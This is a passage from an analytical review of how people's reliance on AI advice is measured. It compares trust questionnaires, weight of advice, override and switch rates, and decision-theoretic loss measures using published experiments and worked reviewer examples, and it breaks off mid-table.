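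These correlations look much stronger than Patton's partly because they use group averages. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, and every rating is equally common. The ratings then have a correlation of 1 with the group averages but only about 0.25 with individual decisions, because at any level of trust people sometimes switch and sometimes don't.

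Pooling everyone's decisions also makes it hard to tell whether the ratings predict differences between people or changes within a person. Switch rates could be lower at low ratings because people who always report low trust rarely switch, or because people switch less when their own trust falls. An employer choosing among reviewers would need evidence of the first, while one deciding when to warn a reviewer would need evidence of the second.

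### The case for questionnaires

Lee and See's account suggests that the correlation should be weak, because it treats trust as only one of several influences on behaviour. If so, adding the other influences should improve the prediction, and some evidence supports this. In Patton's own experiments, in which participants managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A confident expert and a nervous beginner might therefore report the same trust in a system and use it very differently. The aviator study fits this account less well, because it found no effect of trust even with workload and task type included in its models, though it could easily have missed a small one.

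Another argument is that a general attitude should predict the sum of many actions better than any single action. A person may reject one recommendation because they're tired or already know the answer, and such accidents tend to cancel out over many decisions. If trust has a correlation of *r* with each decision, and the decisions have an average correlation of *c* with one another, then its correlation with the total over *n* decisions is:

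r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

If trust correlates at 0.10 with each decision, and the decisions correlate at 0.10 with one another, trust correlates at about 0.28 with the total over 30 decisions. But measuring single decisions instead of totals doesn't explain why the reviewed scales predict behaviour so weakly. Patton's correlations generally concern how often people used or followed automation, which already combines many decisions, and their mean was still only 0.15. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would compare people's general trust in AI with their behaviour across many systems and several months.

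Stated trust might also predict whether people adopt a system better than it predicts what they do with each recommendation. Patton cites a theory by Hoff and Bashir that supports this idea, which holds that trust and reliance should be more closely related when people are free to choose and can tell how much the automation helps. However, in six of the correlations Patton lists, the behaviour was use of the automation, the category that includes switching it on and comes closest to adoption. Weighted by number of participants, these correlations average only about 0.04. They don't settle the question, because the largest sample had 23 people and switching automation on during an experiment is a much smaller commitment than taking up a new tool at work.

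Another plausible reason to ask about trust is that people may report distrust before they complain or refuse to use a system, although these studies recorded neither. For example, a claims handler who has to open every AI summary might report her distrust in a questionnaire months before she complains to a manager or stops using the system.

There is better evidence that trust ratings can help someone decide when to intervene. Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI give reasons why it might be wrong whenever a participant's latest trust rating was above 8. Participants then accepted 10% to 23% less of its wrong advice than those who saw no such reasons, and their final decisions were more accurate. Giving the reasons every time helped less, so the ratings seem to have identified when people needed a warning. The researchers also tried to infer trust from recorded behaviour alone, but could not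 reliably identify when it was high or low. Ratings after every problem are practical in a 30-problem experiment, but a doctor or claims handler who had to give one after every decision might soon start entering the same number each time.

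## Measures that take account of whether the AI was right

Weight of advice, override rates and usage logs do not show whether people were right to trust the system, because none of them includes the correct answer. The same is true of trust ratings, even if people give them honestly after every decision.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works out how much this matters. If an AI is right in two thirds of yes-or-no cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases, their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%. It is 100% if they override exactly the AI's errors, and 33.3% if they override only correct outputs. The range narrows as people follow the AI more often, and if they always follow it, their accuracy is simply the AI's. In yes-or-no cases:

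final accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases with a justified override − share with an unjustified override

An override rate is the sum of the last two terms, and accuracy depends on their difference. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for often confusing how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the first answer

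Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. To count cases of either, a researcher needs the AI's output, the final decision and the correct answer. The share of the AI's errors that a person accepts is 1 minus the catch rate, which is the share they reject.

These counts do not distinguish people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore start from the initial judgement and leave out every case where it matches the AI's output. If the person keeps an answer that the AI also gave, nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on. If the person abandons it, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that the result has much to do with reliance. In a yes-or-no task, the remaining cases are those where either the person or the AI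 was right at first, but not both. They give two measures:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance is the switch rate for correct advice, and relative self-reliance is 1 minus the switch rate for wrong advice. Someone who always picked the better answer would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues consider scoring 1 on both a mostly theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise.

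### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two reviewers each handle 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is wrong on 10 of them. Each reviewer records a first answer, sees the AI's output and then gives a final answer.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors the reviewer first disagreed with | 9 | 8 |
| AI errors the reviewer finally rejected | 8 | 2 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer first disagreed with | 6 | 32 |
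| Correct outputs the reviewer finally rejected | 4 | 10 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |
| Switch rate | 3/15 = 20% | 28/40 = 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 8/9 = 0.89 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Relative AI reliance | 2/6 = 0.33 | 22/32 = 0.69 |
| Catch rate | 8/10 = 80% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Final accuracy | 94% | 82% |

The reviewers would look the same in an override log. Their switch rates differ widely, but a manager who saw only those rates might decide that Reviewer A was too stubborn and needed training.

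Whether the AI helps Reviewer B depends on the comparison. Reviewer B's first answers were right in 66 cases and the final ones in 82, so an experimenter would report a large benefit. But the AI alone would have been right in 90. Reviewer B corrects two of the AI's errors and introduces ten new ones, so the organisation would get better decisions by using the AI's output unreviewed.

Which reviewer under-relies more on the AI depends on the definition. Reviewer A rejected 4 of the AI's 90 correct outputs (4%) and Reviewer B rejected 10 (11%), so Reviewer B under-relies more by this measure. Among the correct outputs they first disagreed with, Reviewer A still rejected 4 of 6 (67%) and Reviewer B 10 of 32 (31%), so Reviewer A under-relies more. The second comparison is uncertain because a good reviewer rarely disagrees with correct output at first. Reviewer A did so only six times, so their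 true relative AI reliance could plausibly be from about 0.10 to 0.70.

Relative self-reliance is the closest of these measures to the catch rate, but the two can come apart. If nobody who first shares the AI's mistake later rejects it, then:

catch rate = share of AI errors the person first disagreed with × relative self-reliance

For Reviewer A this is 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.80. A reviewer who noticed one error in ten and kept their correct answer in that case would have a relative self-reliance of 1 but a catch rate of 10%. Relative self-reliance measures whether people keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts it, but an overseer also has to have the correct answer in the first place.

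### Why researchers need both numbers

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right about 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was wrong on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 0.30 without highlights and 0.39 with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 0.72 without highlights and 0.69 with them, which was not a detectable difference.

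The group without highlights mostly kept their first answers, switching in 30% of disagreements when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this group could hardly tell it from correct advice. With highlights, the figures were a little better, at 39% and 31%. The two groups' average trust ratings, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, did not reflect this change.

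A similar problem affects attempts to reduce over-reliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, then a leading language model, on questions from the American law school admission test and on how many beans were in a jar. Some saw a warning to verify the advice, some saw highlights on words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and some got reasoning that left them to work out the answer. These changes could reduce over-reliance significantly, but they tended to make people use less of the good advice too. If the study had measured only over-reliance, the changes would have looked successful. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law school questions.

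The jar task also shows that "right" and "wrong" need a different meaning for numerical advice. One jar held 403 chickpeas. Advice of 300 is far too low, but following it would improve the estimate of someone who first guessed 150 and worsen that of someone who first guessed 390. A researcher therefore has to compare the advice's error with the error of each person's own estimate.

Averages can also hide opposite mistakes. In an experiment with 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, found that participants who overestimated their own performance on logic questions tended to rely too little on the AI. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes seemed to help this group, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately afterwards. The researchers suspect that the tutorial made these participants feel superior to the AI.

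### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on one way to score these cases. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took what the reviewers call the traditional view and counted accepted errors and rejected correct outputs, regardless of the person's first answer. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' pair of measures. The other two followed the "dominance" view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, and judged whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

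The views differ most over cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake and the person never notices. These cases count as over-reliance in the traditional view and as "detrimental reliance" in the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues leave them out. For oversight, they are uncaught errors like any other. Two of Reviewer B's eight uncaught errors were of this kind, and relative self-reliance excludes both.

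The labels also conflict. Dropping a wrong answer for the AI's correct one is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. Rates of over-reliance may therefore not be comparable across papers, because the term can refer to a failure in one paper and a success in another.

Most of the evidence comes from people with little at stake. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, seven simulated the AI, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, though some of the others captured under-reliance through relative AI reliance. Most also measured single encounters with a system, so their results are a weak guide to how a radiologist will rely on a program after using it every day for a year.

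### Clinicians with similar agreement

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's and then gave a final one. The paper reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although its descriptions of the four studies add up to 314 people. About 12,000 of the decisions come from a single study of endoscopy videos, and most of the AIs were simulated.

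Agreement with the AI was similar in all four studies, from 71% to 81%, but its influence was not. The clearest contrast is between 12 radiologists who looked for knee injuries on MRI scans and seven orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures on X-rays:

| | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 72% |
| Decisions changed after seeing the AI's | 6% | 24% |
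| Odds of a correct decision, with the AI against without | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The influence index is the rise in agreement with the AI between the first and final decisions, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. The MRI radiologists mostly agreed with the AI because they had already reached the same diagnosis. Wrong advice almost never misled them, but when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer several times as often as they switched.

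The comparison has weaknesses. The X-ray results come from only 84 decisions, made by seven orthopaedists who each read 12 X-rays. The MRI index of zero is also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by specialism and type of AI support, in which all four groups have a positive index, from 0.04 to 0.15. All four are still well below the X-ray figure, and the gap in changed decisions is in the same direction.

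Campagner and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance that uses the cases Schemmer and colleagues discard. The clinician gets credit for becoming more confident when both the clinician and the AI are right, and for becoming less confident when both are wrong. The score therefore reflects influence that leaves the decision unchanged, such as the gain in confidence that close advice produced in the experiment on distances between capitals. But a radiologist who is already completely sure of a correct diagnosis cannot become more confident, so gets no credit for the case. The MRI group's low score (0.28, against 0.46 to 0.52 in the other studies) may be partly due to such certainty.

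### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Someone can lose accuracy by following an AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two kinds of error. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, in effect the switch rate. It also compares the person's results with three reference points.

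The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always using the person's own answer or always using the AI's. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case itself, and picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff. Guo and colleagues also calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but chooses the best cases in which to do so. This score falls between the person's actual score and the benchmark. With one point for each correct answer, and an ideal decision-maker who can always tell who is right, the two reviewers compare as follows:

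| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93 | 90 |
| Benchmark | 99 | 98 |
| Ideal choice of cases at the reviewer's own switch rate | 96 | 94 |
| Actual score | 94 | 82 |
| Points lost by switching too often or too rarely | 3 | 4 |
| Points lost by switching in the wrong cases | 2 | 12 |

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 6 points for Reviewer A and 8 for Reviewer B. Reliance loss, the loss from the wrong rate, is 0.5 for both reviewers. Discrimination loss, the loss from choosing the wrong cases, is 0.33 for Reviewer A and 1.5 for Reviewer B. Signal detection theory similarly separates how readily people say yes from how well they tell cases apart.

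On this definition both reviewers under-rely. The ideal decision-maker would have switched in 40% of Reviewer A's disagreements and 80% of Reviewer B's, compared with their actual 20% and 70%. Reviewer B counts as relying on the AI too little even though B accepted eight of the AI's ten errors. B also rejected ten correct outputs, so advice to trust the AI more, or less, would not address the real problem, which is that B cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

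Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which tested whether explanations helped people answer law school admission questions with an AI. The explanations did not clearly help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by using their answers as well. The experiment therefore could not have shown people improving on the AI, however well they relied on it.

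Campagner and colleagues object that this approach ignores the rejection of wrong advice. That is true of the reliance level but not of discrimination loss, which rises whenever someone accepts wrong advice in place of correct advice. The benchmark is a more serious problem. If every case is different, the data cannot show what an ideal decision-maker could have known in advance, and the calculation above uses hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat such a result as an upper limit and estimate a lower limit by grouping similar cases. The method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not cover someone who settles on a number in between.

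Individual decisions can also be judged with or without hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person could have expected the AI to do better than they would. Suppose a doctor follows a program that is right 95% of the time on a kind of scan she reads correctly 70% of the time. By the outcome standard, she has over-relied whenever the program is wrong. By the strategy standard, she has done nothing wrong unless something about the scan should have warned her. Collins's defence of people who followed an apparently accurate AI rests on the same distinction. The strategy standard is fairer to the doctor, but the error harms the patient either way, so an organisation that wants to know how many errors get through has to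 count outcomes.

### What these measures require

All of these measures require knowing the correct answer. Experimenters know it because they choose the questions, but workplaces often learn it late or never. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Experts can judge past cases instead, but they may disagree, as the reviewers of drug alerts in Seoul often did. Raees and Papangelis add that generative AI often has no single correct output, and that the same output may be more valuable to some users than to others.

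The information a workplace does get can be misleading, because people tend to look into cases where someone objected. If a manager checked only Reviewer B's 12 overrides, the manager would find two caught errors and ten false alarms. The manager would miss the eight errors that Reviewer B accepted, so Reviewer B would appear to have caught every error.

Accurate systems also make few errors to count. If a system is wrong once in 500 cases, a reviewer who handles 5,000 will see about ten errors, and catching one more or one fewer changes the catch rate by 10 percentage points. Experimenters avoid this problem by making errors common, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but people may be less alert when errors are rare.

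Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and Guo and colleagues' losses also require an initial judgement, which takes time and may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In an experiment on predicting rearrest, Guo and colleagues found that people who recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Bo and colleagues defend the two-step design by arguing that paid online participants who see the advice immediately have little reason to think for themselves, which can make over-reliance look artificially high. However, people clearing a queue of cases at work may have just as little reason to think for themselves.

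An organisation can calculate the catch rate and the traditional rates of over- and under-reliance without an initial judgement from the reviewer. It can draw a random sample of finished cases, including those where the reviewer accepted the output, and have someone establish the correct answer for each without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided.

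## Do the four measures capture different things?

Establishing the correct answer for a sample of finished cases is expensive, so an organisation will be tempted to use whichever of the four measures it already collects. That would do little harm if weight of advice, override rates, usage logs and trust ratings all reflected a single tendency to rely on AI. The argument that they do not has four premises:

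- Two measures can disagree even when both are accurate.
- When researchers take several measures from the same people, the results correlate weakly.
- The same change in conditions moves the measures differently.
- Random error in the measurements does not explain this.

### How accurate measures can disagree

Suppose a university adviser scores each student's risk of dropping out from 0 to 100 and offers extra support to those scored 60 or above. The adviser gives a first score, sees an AI's score, and then gives a final one.

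| Student | First score | AI's score | Final score | Weight of advice | Extra support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 80 | 50 | 0.25 | Still no |
| Ben | 58 | 62 | 60 | 0.50 | Changes to yes |
| Carla | 20 | 80 | 50 | 0.50 | Still no |
| David | 58 | 78 | 60 | 0.10 | Changes to yes |

The adviser moved ten points in Anna's case without changing the decision, but moved only two in Ben's and changed it. Carla's case has a higher weight of advice than David's, but the decision changed only in David's. An adviser who always responded as in Anna's and Carla's cases would have a higher mean weight of advice than one who always responded as in Ben's and David's (0.375 versus 0.30), but a switch rate of zero rather than 100%.

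In each case, the usage log would show that the adviser looked at the AI's score. Even two counts of the same yes-or-no decisions can give different results. The two reviewers both overrode 12% of outputs, but their switch rates were 20% and 70%.

Such disagreements might still be rare. Across hundreds of students, an adviser who moves further towards the AI's estimates will usually cross the cut-off more often too, so weight of advice and switch rate could be closely related in practice.

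*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports both how far an AI assistant moved students' confidence towards its answer and whether it convinced them. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. On the first four questions the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, the assistant that had always been right moved confidence 14 points further than the one that had been right half the time (p = 0.026). It also convinced more students, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.086).

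A paper would have reported an effect of the assistant's record if it had measured only confidence, but not if it had measured only choice. However, both differences were in the same direction, and a yes-or-no choice contains less information than a confidence slider, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the two measures reflect different things.

### How weakly they correlate

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured trust, agreement and switching in one experiment. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 second-year students, participants saw grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debts, along with an AI's prediction of whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then made their own prediction. The researchers set the AI's predictions in advance so that 11 of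 the 15 were right (73%), close to the 70% accuracy people achieved alone in a pilot study.

About half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the others recorded their own before seeing it. Within each group, about half also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. Participants didn't learn whether they had been right until the end. After the last case, they filled in Madsen and Gregor's trust scale without its questions on understanding and personal attachment.

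| Measures | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and agreement rate | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Trust and switch rate | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Agreement rate and switch rate | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.77 |

Stated trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in either kind of behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, the more trusting of two participants would also agree with the AI more often in about 58% of pairs. Researchers often want a correlation of at least 0.70, or sometimes 0.50, before they treat two measures as capturing the same thing. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are related but distinct.

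Much of the 0.70 correlation between agreement and switching comes from arithmetic, because every switch to the AI's answer adds to the agreement rate. Participants agreed with 73.3% of predictions and switched in 34.7% of initial disagreements, which implies that roughly 59% of their first answers already matched the AI's. If two people both start at 59% and one has a switch rate 30 points higher, that person's agreement rate will be about 12 points higher, whatever their reasons for switching.

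Correlations of about this size between trust and behaviour are common, though Patton and Wickens found a lower average, and the small study of Army aviators found no link. In *Guided By AI* (2024), an experiment in which people explored data with suggestions from an AI, trust correlated with use of the suggestions at 0.31 on an easy task and 0.25 on a hard one. The paper takes this as support for using behaviour as an indicator of trust, while Spillner and colleagues take almost the same correlation as evidence that trust and behaviour are distinct. Both agree that the link is weak and differ mainly in how strong a link they require.

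Fewer studies compare trust with how far people's estimates move. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), participants made an estimate, saw a model's prediction and estimated again. Those who reported more trust mostly revised their estimates more, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.079). Trust level accounted for about 7% of the variation in how far people moved, similar to the share in Spillner and colleagues' experiment. The study found no detectable relationship between how useful people said the model was and how much they revised. It measured only the distance moved, which can be large even at a low weight of advice if the participant started far from the prediction.

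The link between trust and use can depend on which feature people use. In *Show me the evidence*, a study of an AI fact-checking tool, trust was less closely related to using the AI's explanations (a correlation of 0.26) than to using its verdicts, and people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less. A log that counted every click would therefore combine the use of verdicts and explanations, which rises with trust, with the use of evidence, which falls as trust rises.

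### When the same change has different effects

A weak correlation between two measures can have many causes. An experiment gives stronger evidence that they capture different things if changing one condition affects them differently, since random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects.

In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, recording a first answer raised the odds that participants accepted a wrong prediction by about 58%. It also seemed to raise overall agreement, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06). It had no general effect on stated trust. Among people who saw explanations, trust was higher for those who recorded a first answer than for those who didn't (3.34 against 3.09 on a five-point scale), but among people who saw no explanations it was slightly lower (3.20 against 3.25). The researchers found no such interaction for acceptance of wrong predictions.

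Knowledge of the subject showed the opposite pattern. People who said they knew enough to judge the students' prospects reported more trust in the AI but did not follow it detectably more.

Together, the two results are stronger evidence that the behavioural measure and the trust questionnaire capture different things. If both measures reflected one tendency, a less sensitive questionnaire could explain why the two-step design affected behaviour but not trust. But knowledge should then have affected behaviour at least as clearly as it affected trust.

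Participants rated their knowledge and their trust in the same questionnaire, which may have inflated the link between the two. The result for wrong predictions also depends on four cases, which were the same for everyone. And the measures sometimes change together. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the two-step design reduced both over-reliance and stated trust. They also cite a study of veterinary radiologists who agreed with an AI less often in a two-step design. The effect of recording a first answer evidently varies by task, so Spillner and colleagues' result may not apply to other tasks.

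Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, compared the source of advice people said they preferred with the advice that changed their forecasts of geopolitical events. Participants preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, and in a second study they preferred a combination of the two on both subjects. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. Persuasiveness depended on how far the advice was from the person's own forecast and how confident the advisor was compared with them.

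Someone can prefer one source and still trust both, so preference is not quite the same as trust. Even so, an organisation that surveyed its forecasters and then bought the system they preferred might find that advice moved their forecasts no further than before.

*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022), a plan for a further study, summarises three earlier studies. Participants chose combined advice more often than advice from people or algorithms alone, even when viewing advice reduced the bonus they could earn. But when they received advice by default, its source made no difference to how they revised their forecasts. They revised only about half the time, although the advice would have made them more accurate on average. A log of which advice people opened would therefore have matched their stated preference for combined advice, but their revised forecasts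 would not. This suggests that choosing to consult a source and being influenced by it may be separate behaviours.

The measure used seems to have determined which way feedback on accuracy shifted people's preference between algorithms and human judgement. When people predicted an outcome from several facts, such as a student's final grade from attendance and test scores, researchers found that they favoured algorithms' forecasts without feedback and human judgement with it. Researchers found the opposite effect in studies where people extended a series of past values, such as monthly sales.

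In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) noticed that the two groups of studies also differed in how they measured people's response. The first group asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecast and a human one, while the second showed people advice and measured how much of it they took. When Harvey and De Baets had people choose between forecasts of a time series, the contradiction over feedback disappeared. The contradiction therefore appears to have been caused by the kind of measure, not the kind of forecast.

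Even for a perfectly rational person, a small change in belief can reverse every choice between their own forecast and an algorithm's while hardly affecting the weight they give its advice. Someone who believes that their own error variance is 5 and the algorithm's is 4 should choose the algorithm's forecast if they have to pick one. If they can combine the two, the formula for the best weight gives the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.56. If feedback then convinces them that the algorithm's error variance is really 6, they should choose their own forecast every time, but the best weight falls only to 0.45.

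This explains how feedback could affect one measure much more than the other, but not why the effects would go in opposite directions. The older advice-taking studies used different participants and materials, which may also have mattered, as may the accuracy of the advice. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, people with feedback sided with an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time, compared with 38% and 48% without feedback. So even when the measure stays the same, whether feedback increases reliance depends partly on how good the advice is. Randomly assigning people to the two kinds of task, with the same forecasts and feedback, would show how much of the difference is due to the measure.

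### Whether people shun or favour algorithms

Differences between measures also help explain a long dispute. *Algorithm aversion*, a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use its forecasts, even though its forecasts were better than their own. Logg and colleagues' experiments suggested instead that people favour algorithms.

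Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own or another person's. Logg and colleagues used weight of advice, which they say captures a "somewhat different psychological phenomenon" from such a choice. People can be so attached to an intuition that they follow it even while admitting that another answer is more likely to be right, so they may endorse an advisor and still not act on the advice.

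The findings also conflict less than they are reputed to. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, chose its forecasts more often than a human's. Other researchers had cited Dietvorst and colleagues' paper as evidence that people generally distrust algorithms. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, with 403 participants, the preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. A person who rejects an algorithm's answer in favour of their own may be overconfident without distrusting algorithms.

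Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, argue that the usual choice task exaggerates algorithm aversion because people feel ownership of a forecast they have worked on and know how they made it, while the algorithm's reasoning is hidden. Kotzian and colleagues therefore gave practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm, and asked them to make their own forecast from both. They found very little aversion, although practitioners noticed superior performance more readily in a human than in an algorithm. Practitioners' stated trust in a forecast did not affect how much they used it.

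This design avoids people's attachment to their own forecasts, but it measures something different. A manager who combines two reports from subordinates may behave as the practitioners did, but a doctor who has already made a diagnosis has to give something up to accept an AI's. An experiment that doesn't require this would be less like the doctor's work.

Two recent meta-analyses suggest that the choice of measure only partly explains why results differ between studies. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Appreciation of AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. But the largest contrast the paper reports is between situations. People favoured AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need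 for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans by half a standard deviation.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people, found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation among consumers. It describes this resistance as often an artefact of how researchers study it, since the effects shrank as the studies became more realistic. The effects also varied with the type of AI and the field, and have become less negative over time. A claim that people shun algorithms is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the task, the alternative to the AI and the year. Differences in measures and in people's circumstances each explain some of the conflicting findings.

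### How much random error can explain

Two measures of the same thing will correlate weakly if either contains a lot of random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. A standard formula uses it to estimate what the correlation would be without the error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

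If the observed correlation is 0.25 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.25/√0.56, or about 0.33. Trust would then account for 11% of the variation in behaviour instead of 6%, which is still a weak relationship. The two reliabilities would have to average about 0.25 for the corrected correlation to be perfect.

Reliabilities of 0.7 or 0.8 are reasonable for a questionnaire, but optimistic for behaviour in a short experiment. Each agreement rate in Spillner and colleagues' study comes from 15 yes-or-no decisions. If every participant had had the same 73.3% chance of agreeing with each prediction, luck alone would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 0.114. The actual standard deviation was 0.125, so by this calculation the agreement rate's reliability was only about 0.18. It was probably somewhat higher, because some cases were easier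 than others, which reduces the spread due to luck. The switch rate was based on only about six initial disagreements per person, but people differed more in it, and the same method gives a reliability of roughly 0.5.

The correction then depends heavily on which reliability is right. Starting from an observed correlation of 0.25:

| Reliability of trust | Reliability of behaviour | Corrected correlation |
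|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

In the worst case, the true correlation between trust and agreement would exceed the looser threshold of 0.50, but not 0.70. The observed correlation of 0.25 is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.35, so the corrected value in the last row could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.87. The claim that random error cannot explain the weak correlations is therefore the least secure of the four premises, at least for experiments this short. The switch rate is stronger evidence of a real difference, since its corrected correlation with trust is only about 0.37.

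The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. The agreement and switch rates break this assumption because the same lucky or careless decisions enter both. Their errors are therefore correlated, which raises the observed correlation instead of lowering it, and the formula would turn 0.70 into an impossible correlation above 2. Trust ratings that people give after deciding can have the same problem.

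If feedback really does make people choose algorithms less often but give algorithms' advice more weight, random error in measuring a single tendency could not explain that pattern. Random error makes effects harder to detect, but it does not systematically turn an increase into a decrease.

### One tendency, two or four

A single general tendency to rely on AI, measured badly by each method, could explain some of these results but not easily all of them. Most of the correlations are positive, and some would be much higher without random error. The choice of method also affects the correlations. Reported and logged use are supposed to be the same quantity, yet they correlate at only about 0.38. A correlation of 0.25 between a trust questionnaire and recorded behaviour may therefore be low in large part because people are asked in one case and observed in the other. But a single tendency does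 not easily explain why people preferred one source of forecasts and were moved equally by the others, or why feedback had opposite effects on choosing and taking advice.

Spillner and colleagues favour the view that the measures capture two things, an attitude and a behaviour. Their correlations and Lee and See's account both fit this view. The evidence that all the behavioural measures capture the same thing is weaker, because agreement and switching overlap by definition. Two behaviours also differed in Himmelstein's study, where participants followed their preferences when choosing which advice to view but not when revising their forecasts.

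The argument for four separate constructs rests mostly on how the measures are defined. The example of the adviser's four students shows that weight of advice and switch rate are different quantities, but it doesn't show that people have a separate disposition for each. Someone's height in centimetres and whether they can reach a shelf are also different quantities, but their height explains whether they can reach it.

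The evidence best supports at least two constructs, trust and behaviour, and behaviour may divide further into consulting a system and being influenced by it. An employer can act without settling how many constructs there are. Even if the true correlation between trust and following the AI were as high as 0.50, the more trusting of two employees would follow it less in a third of pairs. A trust survey therefore could not identify which individuals follow the system too readily.

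### A study that could decide

To separate the three readings, researchers would have to measure each supposed construct by more than one method in the same people. Psychologists call this a multitrait-multimethod design. For reliance on AI, it might look like this:

| Quality | Measured from behaviour | Measured by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Belief revision | Weight of advice | How far people think the AI changed their estimates |
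| Following recommendations | Switch and override rates | How often people think they overrode the AI |
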